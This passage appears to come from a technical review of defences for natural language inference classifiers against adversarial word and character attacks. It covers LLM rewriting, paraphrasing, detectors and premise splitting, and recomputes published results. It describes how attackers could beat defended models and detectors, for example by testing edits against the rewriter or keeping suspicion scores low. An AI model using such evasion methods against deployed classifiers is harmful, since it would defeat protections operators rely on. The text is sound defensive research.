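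The table shows the attack success rate (%) against GPT-3.5 for each kind of edit alone, for the best of all nine, and for the best of all nine with LLAMOS in place.

| Edit to the premise | MNLI matched | MNLI mismatched | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put typos in up to two words | 14.3 | 14.8 | 8.6 |
| Change up to two letters | 17.8 | 18.8 | 11.1 |
| Add up to two characters at the end | 12.5 | 12.7 | 7.3 |
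| Replace up to two words with synonyms | 4.3 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| Delete up to two unimportant words | 5.6 | 5.6 | 4.2 |
| Add up to two neutral words | 10.4 | 9.8 | 7.6 |
| Add a meaningless handle such as "@fasuv3" | 13.9 | 12.8 | 8.9 |
| Paraphrase | 8.8 | 9.1 | 7.9 |
| Change the sentence structure | 11.1 | 9.4 | 9.8 |
| Best of all nine | 44.00 | 43.51 | 34.30 |
| Best of all nine, with LLAMOS | 17.66 | 5.65 | 8.91 |

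On these figures, LLAMOS stopped more than half of the successful attacks on matched MNLI and nearly nine in ten on mismatched MNLI. But altered letters and stray characters were among the most effective edits, and a spelling corrector or a few string rules could undo many of those. Replacing words with synonyms hardly worked against GPT-3.5, so the results provide little evidence of how well LLAMOS would defend against TextFooler.

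### How far to trust the LLAMOS figures

Lin and Zhao do not state how many items they tested. Their clean scores are consistent with 128 items per task; for example, 66.41% is 85 out of 128. If they did use 128, the 5.65% attack success rate on mismatched MNLI represents about five successful attacks. Without the defence, attacks succeeded at almost the same rate on both versions of MNLI, but with it they succeeded three times as often on the matched version. The genres in the two versions do not obviously explain this difference.

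The figures without the defence also seem to come from a different experiment. On all six tasks, they match Xu and colleagues' published rates to two decimal places. Xu and colleagues used the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 and averaged over four task prompts, two of which included worked examples. Lin and Zhao name the June version and list a single prompt for each task. Changing only the wording of the prompt moved the success rate on mismatched MNLI between 38% and 49%, so some of the apparent gain or loss may not be due to rewriting.

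The attacks in the main tests appear to have been chosen without the defence in place. PromptAttack found a version of the input that fooled undefended GPT-3.5, and LLAMOS then had to repair only that version. An attacker with access to the defended system could pass all nine versions through LLAMOS and submit whichever still fooled the model.

Choosing the best of nine attempts also exaggerates what any defence achieves. GPT-3.5 at its default settings can give a different answer when asked the same question again. Suppose this happens 4% of the time, roughly the success rate of the synonym edits. Nine attempts would then produce at least one error on 31% of items, even if the edits had no effect. Making a harmless change and querying the model a tenth time would correct nearly all of those errors, so the change would look like an excellent defence. Resubmitting the attacked texts without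 rewriting them would show how much of the gain comes from simply asking again.

The accuracy figures also don't fit the attack's success rate. On mismatched MNLI, defended GPT-3.5 scored 67.44% under attack, while undefended GPT-3.5 scored 66.41% on clean items. That difference is about one item out of 128 and could easily be chance. But if the attack overturned 5.65% of correct answers, accuracy should have dropped from 66.41% to 62.7%. To finish at 67.44%, the system must either have corrected about six items that GPT-3.5 originally got wrong or have started from a clean accuracy of about 71.5%.

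A higher clean score seems more likely. The accuracies that Lin and Zhao list for single edits also imply one, and those accuracies follow the attack success rates that Xu and colleagues published for undefended GPT-3.5. For changes to the sentence structure, for example, Lin and Zhao list 65.10%, which is about what a clean score of 71.9% becomes after a relative reduction of 9.42%, the published success rate. So they probably calculated accuracy under attack from a success rate and a clean score instead of counting correct answers. This does not explain why the clean score was 66% in one place and 71 to 72% in another. Rewriting may have made ordinary items easier, or the score may have varied between runs.

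### When the rewriter needs to know the answer

The LLAMOS prompt includes an instruction to rewrite an attacked sentence so that it receives its correct label, but it does not include the label, so the rewriter has to work it out. The rewriter receives the premise, the hypothesis and the question about how they relate, which is all the information it needs to solve the task.

Suppose the premise is "The shop stopped trading last spring" and the hypothesis is "Customers can still buy bread there". A rewriter that detects the contradiction could change the premise to "The shop closed last spring and no longer sells bread". This pair would be much easier to classify, but the rewriter would have done the inference and passed its conclusion to the classifier. A written explanation does much the same when a model produces it before the label. If the rewriter's inference was wrong, it could pass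 on that error too.

In *Adversarial Text Purification*, Moraffah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2024) prompted GPT-3.5 to rewrite the attacked text, giving it both the wrong label the text had received and the correct label. This raised BERT's accuracy on AG's News under TextFooler from 19.4% to 81.3%. Accuracy was 78% when they removed the instruction to produce text that would earn the correct label, and 52.7% when they asked only for a paraphrase. A working system cannot use the full prompt, because the correct label is what it has to predict. Moraffah and colleagues did not test NLI, where a hint about the label could help the classifier even more, since a small change of wording is enough to convey it.

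Two checks would help settle the matter for LLAMOS. One is to remove the task description and the sentence about the correct label from the prompt. The other is to ask the rewriter for the label directly and see whether it makes the same mistakes as the defended system.

### A contest between two agents

Lin and Zhao also set an attacking agent against the defending one. The attacking agent receives the cleaned text and its correct label, and must reverse the classifier's prediction by changing at most two letters. The defending agent then cleans the result, and the two repeat this for five rounds. The published examples are film reviews, and the accuracies are too high to be those of GPT-3.5 on MNLI.

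| Accuracy (%) | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After cleaning | 96.09 | 84.38 | 83.59 | 91.41 | 90.63 |
| After the next attack | 56.25 | 43.53 | 45.93 | 50.34 | 28.13 |

Lin and Zhao conclude that neither side beat the other. Much of the swing reflects which side acted last. In use, the defence would always act last, just before the classifier, so the upper row is the relevant one. But the attacking agent did not test its edits against the rewriter before submitting them, so that row is still an optimistic estimate.

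In some exchanges, the agents repeated the same edits. The attacking agent changed "appreciate" to "depreciate" in a review, the defending agent changed it back, and both did the same in the next round. The defence can succeed here because "depreciate" makes little sense in the sentence. In another example, the attack inserted "not" before "a charming and often affecting journey" and added a meaningless handle. The rewriter deleted the handle but kept the "not", and the classifier then labelled the review negative, which is correct for the altered text.

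With the basic prompt, the model also missed some obvious additions, such as a sad face at the end of a positive review. Lin and Zhao added a second prompt that describes the attack and asks the model to try again. Accuracy rose from 89.06% to 97.66% against extra characters, and from 66.41% to 92.19% against a stronger version of the attack. As with string rules, someone has to notice the attack before they can write the prompt.

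### Fluent rewrites that change the relation

A rewriter can change the correct label even if it makes no attempt to solve the task. In one of the successes that Moraffah and colleagues present, the original news story reports that consumer prices fell because "a sharp run up in energy costs reversed". TextFooler changed "reversed" to "quashed", among other edits, and GPT-3.5 then produced a fluent sentence in which prices fell "due to a significant increase in energy costs". The classifier correctly labelled this a business story with 99.9% confidence. But the rewrite turned a fall in energy costs into a rise, so if the story were an NLI premise, the correct label for the hypothesis "Energy costs came down" would change from entailment to contradiction.

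Smaller changes can also alter the correct label. "Some of the nurses left early" and "The nurses left early" might pass for paraphrases in conversation, but only the second entails "All the nurses left early". A rewriter may also remove a contradiction that the NLI model is supposed to detect. The LLAMOS guidance asks for text that is "coherent and logical", and a hypothesis that contradicts its premise can look like a mistake.

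Showing the rewriter one text at a time would stop it from inferring the label. But it would then have no information about which details the other text depends on, and it might use different words for the same thing in the two texts. A rewriter given both texts can keep the wording consistent, but it can also infer the label and reveal it in the rewrite. For both designs, a fair test on NLI would have people label the rewritten pairs without seeing the originals, because a correct label from the classifier does not show that the rewrite preserved the meaning.

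### Plain paraphrasing and what it costs

A simpler approach is to ask for a paraphrase without mentioning attacks or labels. Jiang, Shi and colleagues did this with ChatGPT in *Text Laundering* (2023). They also used its paraphrases of 10,000 sentences from the internet to train GPT-2, a much smaller model that can run locally. On AG's News, BERT's accuracy on TextFooler examples rose from 19.9% to 83.3% with ChatGPT and to 70.4% with GPT-2. Moraffah and colleagues reached only 52.7% by paraphrasing with GPT-3.5 on the same task, against the same attack and from almost the same starting accuracy. The prompts and samples differed, and the gap between the results is a reason not to rely on any one of these numbers.

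Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Reformulation is All You Need*, extended the method to three rewrites by GPT-4o: a paraphrase, a summary and a back-translation. The classifier labels each rewrite and the majority label is used, with the summary's label breaking ties. Accuracy rose from 4.7% to 79.1% under TextFooler and from 15.5% to 89.5% under DeepWordBug. Jiang and colleagues attribute these scores to AG's News in one place and to film reviews in another, but they look like film-review scores. Jiang and colleagues also present a rise in clean accuracy from 91.70% to 92.06% as an improvement, but the percentages fit a sample of 277 texts, in which that rise is one more text classified correctly.

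Neither study tested NLI, where summarising looks especially risky. A summary of "The council, which met on Tuesday, approved the budget" may well leave out the day. The label for the hypothesis "The council met on Tuesday" would then change from entailment to neutral. If the paraphrase and the back-translation both kept the day, their shared label would override the summary's, but if all three labels differed, the summary's would be used. The method can also do less if the attacker has paraphrased the whole sentence, since there may be no odd wording left to remove.

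Rewriting is slow compared with the other defences. ATINTER and its classifier took 95 milliseconds per text, compared with 22 for SHIELD, a defence that retrains the classifier. Meta's string rules take about 13 milliseconds. Masking and refilling requires ten passes through the classifier, and the GPT-4o system makes three calls to a large model for every input. LLAMOS adds one call, but the model writes whole sentences in that call, whereas the classifying call returns a single word.

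Using a commercial model also means sending every text to another company. Jiang and colleagues point out that such a model may refuse some inputs, which would be a problem for a filter that has to read abusive posts. The local GPT-2 rewriter avoids this, but it lowered clean accuracy by 2.4 to 8.8 points, depending on the task and the classifier. In the 2025 study, three GPT-2 rewriters voting together lowered it by 2.9 points.

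A language model that can rewrite an NLI premise without changing its relation to the hypothesis can probably judge that relation too. A system that already sends both texts to GPT-4o could therefore request the label instead of a paraphrase and drop the small classifier. Rewriting makes more sense when the classifier has to be kept, for example because other software depends on its scores.

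## Flagging suspicious inputs before deciding how to treat them

Rewriting every input takes time and damages some ordinary text. A system can limit both the delay and the damage by running a detector first. The detector gives each input a suspicion score, and inputs that score below a threshold go straight to the classifier. The system repairs the others, sends them to a different model or refuses to answer.

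### How false alarms add up

Whether a detector helps depends on how common attacks are. Suppose 100 of 10,000 sentence pairs come from attackers and the undefended classifier gets all 100 wrong. The detector flags 90% of the attacked pairs and 10% of the ordinary ones. The repair step restores the right label on 60% of the attacked pairs it changes, but makes a right answer wrong on 8% of the ordinary pairs it changes.

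| Policy | Attacked pairs put right | Ordinary pairs spoiled | Net change in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair everything | 60 | 792 | −732 |
| Repair flagged pairs only | 54 | 79 | −25 |

Repairing only the flagged pairs is far better than repairing everything, but still slightly worse than no defence. With these numbers, it would match no defence if about 1.5% of inputs came from attackers. If the system refuses flagged pairs instead, 990 ordinary users go without an answer to stop 90 attacks. An operator might accept that if a successful attack does much more harm than an ordinary mistake.

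### A detector trained on attacked text

The best direct evidence on NLI comes from *Distinguishing Non-natural from Natural Adversarial Samples for More Robust Pre-trained Language Model* (Wang, Bao and colleagues, 2022). They trained a BERT classifier to label inputs as attacked or ordinary, first using sentences altered in the style of an attack, whether or not the changes fooled a model, and then using examples that did fool the NLI model.

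The defence applies three randomly chosen changes, such as back-translation or synonym swaps, to each flagged input and averages the classifier's scores for the three versions. The table gives percentages for MNLI, where the attacks change only the hypothesis. The SCPN attack paraphrases the whole sentence.

| Attack | Attacks flagged | False alarms | Accuracy, BERT | Accuracy, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
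| DeepWordBug | 97.6 | 9.2 | 18.7 | 70.3 |
| TextFooler | 87.6 | 11.0 | 11.3 | 69.2 |
| BERT-Attack | 86.4 | 13.0 | 9.5 | 65.4 |
| SCPN | 93.0 | 13.4 | 66.9 | 75.0 |

Clean accuracy stayed at 84.0%, even though the detector flagged about one ordinary item in ten. Changing every input would have lowered clean accuracy by one to three points across the four datasets tested, so changing a tenth of them should lower it by a few tenths of a point at most. Wang and colleagues also retrained the classifier on altered text; without this retraining, clean accuracy fell by 0.5 to 1.5 points. Changing every input would have raised accuracy under attack by five to seven points.

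The detection rates come from a separate detector for each attack, which a defender facing an unknown attacker doesn't have. False alarms were only 1.6 to 3.2% on film reviews averaging 215 words, so short NLI texts seem harder to judge.

In another experiment, the attacks had to find texts that fooled undefended BERT and also passed the detector. TextFooler's success rate on MNLI fell from 86.5% to 38.3%, and BERT-Attack's from 89.8% to 15.2%. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that language models are less fragile than people had claimed. But the 38.3% is also a problem for their defence, because a text that passes the detector reaches the classifier unchanged, and if it fools the classifier, it fools the whole system. Losing 38.3% of correct answers would leave accuracy at about 52%, well below the 69.2% in the table. The retrained classifier may resist some of those texts. Even so,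 plain TextFooler, which isn't designed to keep the suspicion score low, was probably too weak a test of the full defence.

The closely related system by Bao and colleagues gives further reason for caution. It also did well on MNLI in their own test, but gave little protection against the attacks in the ATINTER paper.

### Odd wording and fluent attacks

A detector can also work without any examples of attacks, by measuring how surprising the text is to a language model. The usual measure is perplexity. For a text of *k* words,

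perplexity = exp(−(1/k) × Σ ln P(word | the words before it))

A perplexity of 50 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 50 equally likely words.

Ge, Hu and Zhao (2023), in *Towards Trustworthy NLP*, used GPT-2 to compare the perplexity of 20,981 attacked film-review texts with that of their originals. Attacks raised perplexity in every setting. For example, when PWWS was used to attack BERT on short review extracts, the mean rose from 317 to 793. However, the originals had a standard deviation of 618, so many unattacked extracts must have higher perplexity than a typical attacked one. Comparing an attacked text with its own original removes most of that variation, but a detector in use has no access to the original.

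In *ADDMU*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2022) tested several detectors on SNLI with BERT as the classifier. One detector flags inputs on which the classifier's confidence is low, which works because most attacks stop just across the decision boundary. An attacker can evade this detector by searching until the classifier is at least 70% confident in the wrong label.

The ADDMU detector looks for less obvious signs of uncertainty. It runs the classifier ten times with parts of the network randomly switched off and measures how much the scores vary. It also masks a random tenth of the words, 25 times, and measures how far the classifier's confidence in its original answer falls. The table shows the percentage of attacks on SNLI that each detector caught with the threshold set to flag 10% of ordinary items.

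| Detector | TextFooler | TextFooler, confident errors | BAE | BAE, confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 40.2 | 44.1 | 24.8 | 24.9 |
| Classifier's confidence | 56.7 | 26.8 | 41.4 | 18.3 |
| ADDMU | 68.9 | 53.6 | 48.2 | 34.9 |

BAE takes its replacement words from BERT, so they fit the sentence better than TextFooler's. Flagging inputs by perplexity catches only a quarter of BAE's adversarial examples, while flagging at random would catch 10%. ADDMU caught 99.2% of TextFooler's examples on news stories but only 68.9% on SNLI, and Yin and colleagues found that adversarial examples were generally harder to detect in sentence-pair tasks.

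Some of the examples that ADDMU missed contained no error to detect, because the attack had changed the correct label and the classifier was right to change its answer. When people relabelled BAE's examples on short film reviews, 59.7% of those that ADDMU had missed had changed sentiment, as when "a bright sheen" became "a bad sheen". The same is likely to happen on NLI, where replacements from BERT often change the correct label.

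Newer detectors cope better with fluent substitutions, at least on longer texts. In *Alert-ME* (2023), a detector based on explanations of the classifier's decisions was over 90% accurate on every attack except BAE. *RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses ELECTRA, a language model originally trained to spot words that another model had replaced. It masks the five most suspicious tokens and flags the input if the classifier's confidence then shifts by more than about 0.3. On AG's News, with a 10% false-alarm rate, it caught 97.5% of TextFooler's examples and 98.1% of BAE's, compared with 69.5% and 23.0% for detection by perplexity.

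RTD-Guard has no NLI results. Five masks would cover nearly half of an average MNLI text, which would often change the classifier's confidence and set off a false alarm. Zhu and colleagues also note that the least natural words in ordinary text tend to be names and rare terms. Masking "Norway" may not matter in a news story, but in NLI it could remove the only word that makes a hypothesis false.

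A fluent paraphrase of a whole sentence may contain no words that look out of place. The 2022 detector caught 93% of SCPN's paraphrases, but it had been trained on SCPN's output. Today's language models write more smoothly, so it may catch fewer of their paraphrases.

### A hybrid defence around Llama 3

*Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (Abouzaid, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines three defences around the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, on the theory that each makes different mistakes. Two can refuse an input, and the third changes how the model represents it.

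The entropy part measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible first words of the answer:

H = −Σ p ln p

The sum runs over the model's whole vocabulary, and the system refuses the input if H is above a threshold. For FEVER, whose labels (supported, refuted or not enough information) resemble those of NLI, the threshold is 1.62. This is surprisingly high, because a model split evenly between three one-word labels would have an entropy of only 1.10, or 1.58 with logarithms to base 2. Uncertainty between the labels is therefore not enough to trigger a refusal unless the model also assigns some probability to other words.

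The uncertainty part is a version of the model that has learned to state whether it is sure. Abouzaid and colleagues first let the model answer the training questions. They then added "I am sure" to the questions it got right and "I am unsure" to the ones it got wrong, and fine-tuned it on the result. At test time, the certainty score is

c = p(sure) ÷ (p(sure) + p(unsure))

The geometric part works on the vectors that represent the words of the input. It finds *v*, the single direction that accounts for most of the variation among them, and removes it from the matrix of vectors X:

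X ← X − (Xv)vᵀ

The aim is to erase a dominant pattern that attackers exploit. The program then pools the remaining vectors into one representation of the text. This part always gives an answer, so it is not a detector, but the combined system uses the amount it removes as a clue.

A small neural network combines the three parts, using 31 features such as entropy, certainty and word count. It either picks one part to handle each input (learned routing) or weights each part's prediction and adds them up (weighted voting).

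One of the 31 features is the "semantic shift between original and perturbed inputs", but a deployed system has no original to compare with. In a test, this feature could reveal which inputs had been attacked, so the refusal rates under attack may be higher than they would be in deployment.

### Results on FEVER

The attack-by-attack results on FEVER cover only the undefended model. The second column shows the average change in entropy that each attack caused.

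| Attack | Rise in entropy | Accuracy, undefended (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Character edits | 0.12 | 11.72 |
| TextBugger | 0.30 | 2.36 |
| PWWS | 0.48 | 20.37 |
| TextFooler | 0.55 | 35.04 |

The two most damaging attacks raised entropy least, which is a problem for a detector that relies on entropy. This suggests that typos often make the model's predictions wrong without making them uncertain.

For the defended systems, Abouzaid and colleagues pool the attacks and calculate accuracy only on the items a system answers. The last column below is that accuracy multiplied by the share of attacked items answered, which gives the after-attack accuracy on all items. FreeLB is a form of adversarial training that perturbs the word vectors. All figures are percentages.

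| System | Clean, accuracy if answered | Clean, refused | Attacked, accuracy if answered | Attacked, refused | Attacked, right out of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 51.76 | 0 | 24.46 | 0 | 24.5 |
| Entropy | 59.75 | Not reported | 58.10 | 56.38 | 25.3 |
| Uncertainty | 64.48 | Not reported | 63.45 | 43.00 | 36.2 |
| Geometric | 81.65 | 0 | 76.25 | 0 | 76.3 |
| FreeLB | 76.33 | 0 | 67.29 | 0 | 67.3 |
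| Weighted voting | 81.13 | 28.72 | 77.35 | 70.09 | 23.1 |
| Learned routing | 95.10 | 14.11 | 89.38 | 81.11 | 16.9 |

Under attack, learned routing gets fewer items right than the undefended model because it leaves four out of five unanswered. Its clear lead in accuracy holds only for answered items. The geometric part alone answers every item and gets 76.3% right.

Routing does better on clean inputs. It answers 81.7% of all clean items correctly, the same as the geometric part, but gets only 4.2% wrong, compared with 18.4% for the geometric part, and refuses the rest. Routing therefore turns most of the errors into refusals without reducing the number of correct answers, which is a gain if a person can deal with the refused items.

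Routing is less favourable under attack, where it avoids wrong answers on about 22% of items but loses right answers on about 59%, compared with the geometric part. That is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least 2.7 times as much harm as a right answer does good. If 1% of 10,000 inputs came from attackers, the system would refuse about 81 attacked inputs and 1,397 ordinary ones.

The paper's attack success rates, which fall from 75.50% to 13.23% with routing, are inconclusive. For entropy and weighted voting, the published rate exactly equals the share of attacked items that the system answered, so it counts correct answers as successful attacks. Abouzaid and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could target the network that chooses between the parts, but leave adaptive attacks on the whole pipeline to future work.

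### Rejecting text that means nothing

Refusal makes the most sense for an input that has no correct label. In *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021) sorted the words of each hypothesis alphabetically, producing strings such as "back certain distinctions imperative in is looking making on past the". A RoBERTa model kept its original label on 79.1% of MNLI items and 82.6% of SNLI items, where chance would give 33%. Its average confidence on the sorted MNLI items was about 95%.

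Word order evidently matters little to an NLI model. When Gupta and colleagues trained one only on shuffled text, it still scored 84.56% on ordinary MNLI items, compared with 87.31% after normal training. People asked to label scrambled pairs got only 35% right.

The researchers then tried three methods of making the model reject nine kinds of ruined input, including text with its words sorted, shuffled or repeated. The first method rejects any input on which the model's confidence is low. The second also trains the model to be unsure about ruined text. The third adds "invalid" as a fourth label and trains the model on examples of it. The table gives accuracy on clean inputs, then the share of ruined inputs rejected, both in per cent.

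| Method | MNLI | SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, no rejection | 87.31 / 0 | 90.87 / 0 |
| Confidence threshold | 83.40 / 57.95 | 88.01 / 54.68 |
| Training to be unsure, plus threshold | 86.11 / 89.22 | 89.65 / 93.54 |
| Extra "invalid" label | 85.44 / 97.10 | 90.88 / 98.41 |

The extra label works very well and does not lower accuracy on SNLI, though it lowers accuracy on MNLI by nearly two points. It would suit a system that sometimes receives garbled text, for example from a badly scanned document. It is less likely to stop TextFooler, whose output is clumsy but usually still meaningful. A detector of this kind also cannot avoid false alarms entirely, since people marked 7.8% of the untouched sentences as meaningless.

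## Splitting a long premise into sentences

A long premise can mislead a model even without tampering, because the relevant sentence is surrounded by irrelevant ones. Yang (2024), in *Improving the Natural Language Inference robustness to hard dataset by data augmentation*, gives the example of a two-sentence premise about the film director Alan Metter. The first sentence names two of his films, and the second mentions a television special, "The Winds of Whoopie". The hypothesis, that the special was not for cinemas, follows from the second sentence alone. Yang's model answered "neutral" when given both sentences, but "entailment" when given only the second.

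The model was ELECTRA-small, a small relative of BERT. Yang's remedy is to show it one sentence at a time:

1. Cut the premise at every full stop.
2. Classify the first sentence against the whole hypothesis.
3. If the probability of entailment is above 0.8, return "entailment" and stop. If the probability of contradiction is above 0.8, return "contradiction" and stop.
4. Otherwise, move on to the next sentence. If there are none left, return "neutral".

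Truncation is unlikely to be the main problem on ANLI, although Yang blames the fixed input length of such models, which cut off whatever doesn't fit. *Stretching Sentence-pair NLI Models to Reason over Long Documents and Clusters* (Schuster, Chen and colleagues, 2022) puts the average ANLI premise at 80 tokens, and the usual limit is 512. Padding alone also does little harm. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) reports that models of this type kept almost all their accuracy when "and true is true" was repeated five times after the premise. Sentences that look relevant are probably more distracting than this kind of padding.

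### Small gains on ANLI and losses elsewhere

Yang ran no attacks, so the results measure generalisation. With ELECTRA-small trained on SNLI, splitting the premise raised accuracy on the three rounds of ANLI from 30.6% to 34.5%, from 30.8% to 35.9% and from 30.0% to 36.9%. Random guessing would give 33.3%.

The model started below chance because people wrote ANLI to exploit the systematic errors of similar models, so almost any change to its answers would help. Answering "neutral" every time would have added 2.9 points on average, more than half the 5.3 points that splitting added.

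The table gives accuracy in per cent, without splitting and then with it. The ANLI column is the average of the three rounds.

| Training data | ANLI | HANS | MNLI | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 30.5 → 35.8 | 49.1 → 49.4 | 70.6 → 62.3 | 88.2 → 83.3 |
| SNLI and added pairs | 32.7 → 37.4 | 63.7 → 61.6 | 66.0 → 58.1 | 85.3 → 85.1 |
| ANLI round 1 | 36.3 → 37.7 | 49.2 → 48.6 | 42.5 → 43.7 | 46.5 → 44.3 |
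| ANLI round 2 | 40.8 → 39.8 | 48.9 → 47.9 | 41.4 → 38.3 | 37.7 → 36.2 |
| ANLI round 3 | 42.3 → 43.0 | 39.8 → 37.6 | 61.5 → 60.0 | 58.1 → 59.1 |
| SNLI and ANLI round 1 | 36.4 → 37.0 | 48.8 → 49.8 | 68.6 → 63.6 | 86.1 → 84.6 |
| SNLI and ANLI round 2 | 40.9 → 39.1 | 49.0 → 49.3 | 68.0 → 67.4 | 83.1 → 84.3 |
| SNLI and ANLI round 3 | 42.6 → 41.0 | 49.0 → 49.9 | 72.4 → 68.9 | 83.0 → 81.4 |

Splitting lowered the SNLI-trained model's score by 8.3 points on MNLI and 4.9 on SNLI. The drop on SNLI is surprising because most SNLI premises are a single caption with nothing to split. The 0.8 cutoff is the likely cause. If entailment gets a probability of 0.6, an ordinary classifier returns "entailment", but Yang's program returns "neutral". Applying the cutoff only to premises with several sentences would avoid this.

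The gain on HANS came from extra training pairs, not from splitting. Yang made hypotheses from two random nouns and a random verb, such as "The student supports the teacher", and paired each with three premises: the same sentence (entailment), its negation (contradiction) and a version with the nouns swapped (neutral). HANS tests the same kind of swap, so training on these pairs is close to practising for the test directly. The pairs raised accuracy from 49.1% to 63.7%, and splitting then lowered it to 61.6%. Yang also added pairs about birth and death years to teach the model to compare dates. Adding more than a thousand examples brought no further gain.

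Splitting mostly stopped helping once a model had trained on ANLI. The average change over the three rounds then ranged from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 1.5. These models had learned from whole paragraphs, so single sentences were unfamiliar input. Yang concludes that the SNLI model with both techniques is comparable to models trained on hard data. It is comparable to the model trained on ANLI's first round, but the model trained on the third round scored about five points higher.

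### How the rule goes wrong

The program stops at the first sentence that gives a confident prediction, so the order of the sentences can decide the label. Suppose the premise is "The company employed 400 people in 2010. Today it employs 90" and the hypothesis is "The company employs more than 300 people". The correct label is contradiction. A model that is not very sensitive to tense may predict entailment from the first sentence, and the program then never processes the second. If today's figure came first, the program would return the correct label. An attacker who can add text to the premise could exploit this by putting a sentence that produces the label they want at the front.

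The program also misses any hypothesis that takes two sentences to establish. "Every nurse on the ward had a flu jab in May. Ana is a nurse on the ward" entails "Ana had a flu jab in May", but neither sentence does so alone. Pronouns cause a similar problem. The second sentence about Metter begins with "He", so on its own it doesn't support the hypothesis "Alan Metter directed a television special".

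Splitting a premise at every full stop can cut a sentence in two. "The fund lost 3.5 million dollars" becomes "The fund lost 3" and "5 million dollars". Proper sentence splitters avoid this mistake but make others. Glover, Fancellu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting text decomposition methods for NLI-based factuality scoring of summaries*, found that a widely used splitter treated four sentences as one because there were no spaces after the full stops. An attacker could cause the same error by deleting those spaces.

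The chance of an error also grows with the number of sentences. If the model wrongly finds entailment or contradiction in 5% of irrelevant sentences, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one such error is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%, for six irrelevant sentences and about 98% for 80.

### Scoring every sentence before deciding

A better rule scores all the sentences before choosing a label, so their order doesn't matter. The SENTLI system from Schuster and colleagues finds the highest entailment score and the highest contradiction score among the sentences. The higher of the two decides the label if it exceeds 0.5, and otherwise the label is neutral.

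SENTLI can then join the sentences with the highest entailment scores to those with the highest contradiction scores and classify this shorter premise as a whole, which can bring together facts from different parts of the original. On contracts averaging 80 sentences, taking five sentences of each kind raised the average F1 for entailment and contradiction from 0.415 to 0.528. Schuster and colleagues nevertheless expect an ordinary classifier to do well if the hypothesis is short and the whole premise fits within the classifier's input limit, as ANLI premises do. They recommend splitting for longer premises, or when users need to see which sentence determined the label.

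*SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) used splitting to check summaries against news articles. It scores every article sentence against every summary sentence for entailment. The simpler version keeps the best score for each summary sentence and averages these. In the paper's example, the best scores are 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, and the average is 0.67, so two accurate sentences can offset an invented one. A single mistaken high score can also make an invented sentence look supported. The second version therefore counts how many article sentences fall into each of 50 score bands and learns a weight for each band.

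The two versions reached 72.1% and 74.4% balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on consistent summaries and the accuracy on inconsistent ones. A model that read the whole article and summary at once scored 61.3%, but it was trained only on MNLI, while SummaC's was also trained on VitaminC, a fact-checking dataset. The next table separates the effect of splitting from that of the classifier by showing balanced accuracy (%). In every case, the program splits the summary and uses the simpler scoring rule.

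| Study | Classifier's training data | Whole article | One article sentence at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laban and colleagues | MNLI | 57.4 | 70.3 |
| Laban and colleagues | MNLI and VitaminC | 73.1 | 72.1 |
| Glover and colleagues | MNLI | 58.8 | 74.3 |
| Glover and colleagues | ANLI | 60.6 | 72.7 |
| Glover and colleagues | MNLI and VitaminC | 76.4 | 75.1 |

Splitting greatly helped three of the classifiers and slightly hurt the two trained on VitaminC. It seems to help only classifiers that perform poorly on long text. It is also slow. Laban and colleagues processed about 430 articles a minute with splitting, compared with 6,200 for the model that took the whole text at once.

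### Training a model to judge the pieces

Stacey, Minervini and colleagues (2023), in *Atomic Inference for NLI with Generated Facts as Atoms*, tested splitting on ANLI with DeBERTa-base, a much stronger model than Yang's. They compared splitting the premise into sentences with using short facts that GPT-3 had extracted from it. If any sentence or fact contradicts the hypothesis, the system returns "contradiction". If none does but at least one entails it, the system returns "entailment". Otherwise, it returns "neutral".

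They also trained the model to work on pieces, although ANLI has labels only for whole premises. The model gives each piece *i* a contradiction score *aᵢ* between 0 and 1, and part of the training reduces

(max *aᵢ* − *y*)²

where *y* is 1 if the correct label is contradiction and 0 otherwise. On a contradiction item, at least one piece must score high to reduce this error. On any other item, every piece must score low. Entailment has a similar score.

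In the best version, GPT-3 also receives the hypothesis at test time and generates one extra fact from the premise to help check the hypothesis. The table gives accuracy in per cent for models trained on ANLI.

| What the model reads | Training | ANLI, all rounds | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole premise | Ordinary | 58.5 | 85.0 |
| Whole premise | New method | 59.3 | Not reported |
| Sentences | Ordinary | 57.7 | 81.7 |
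| Sentences | New method | 59.1 | 83.7 |
| Facts | Ordinary | 54.9 | 77.2 |
| Facts | New method | 58.4 | Not reported |
| Facts and the extra fact | New method | 60.7 | 80.8 |

Splitting lowered accuracy with ordinary training. The new training method recovered the lost accuracy, but it worked just as well on whole premises. Only the version with the extra fact clearly beat the model that read the whole premise. In that version, a much larger model had already picked out the relevant evidence, so it may have done some of the inference before the classifier read anything, as a rewriter that sees both texts may do. With the larger DeBERTa, even this version scored slightly lower than the whole-premise model, at 67.7% against 68.1%. Every split version did worse than the whole-premise model on RTE, which the models had not trained on.

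Stacey and colleagues also found that no single fact implied the whole hypothesis in 21% of the cases they reviewed, presumably those labelled entailment. Without the extra fact, the figure was 46%.

The main attraction of this design is that users can see which piece decided the label, but that piece may not justify it. For the hypothesis "Toronto Sun Publishing acquired the Ottawa Sun in the late nineties", the ordinarily trained model correctly found a contradiction in a fact that dated the purchase to 1988. It also found a contradiction in a fact about a different buyer in 2015, although that fact is compatible with the hypothesis. When the specially trained model worked without the extra fact, only 24% of the facts it marked as entailing the hypothesis did so according to human labels.

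*MiniCheck* (2024) takes the opposite approach by training a model to combine sentences. GPT-4 wrote training documents in which each fact in a claim can be inferred only by combining two sentences. The resulting 770-million-parameter model reached 74.7% balanced accuracy on a collection of fact-checking datasets, compared with 67.9% and 62.1% for the two versions of SummaC.

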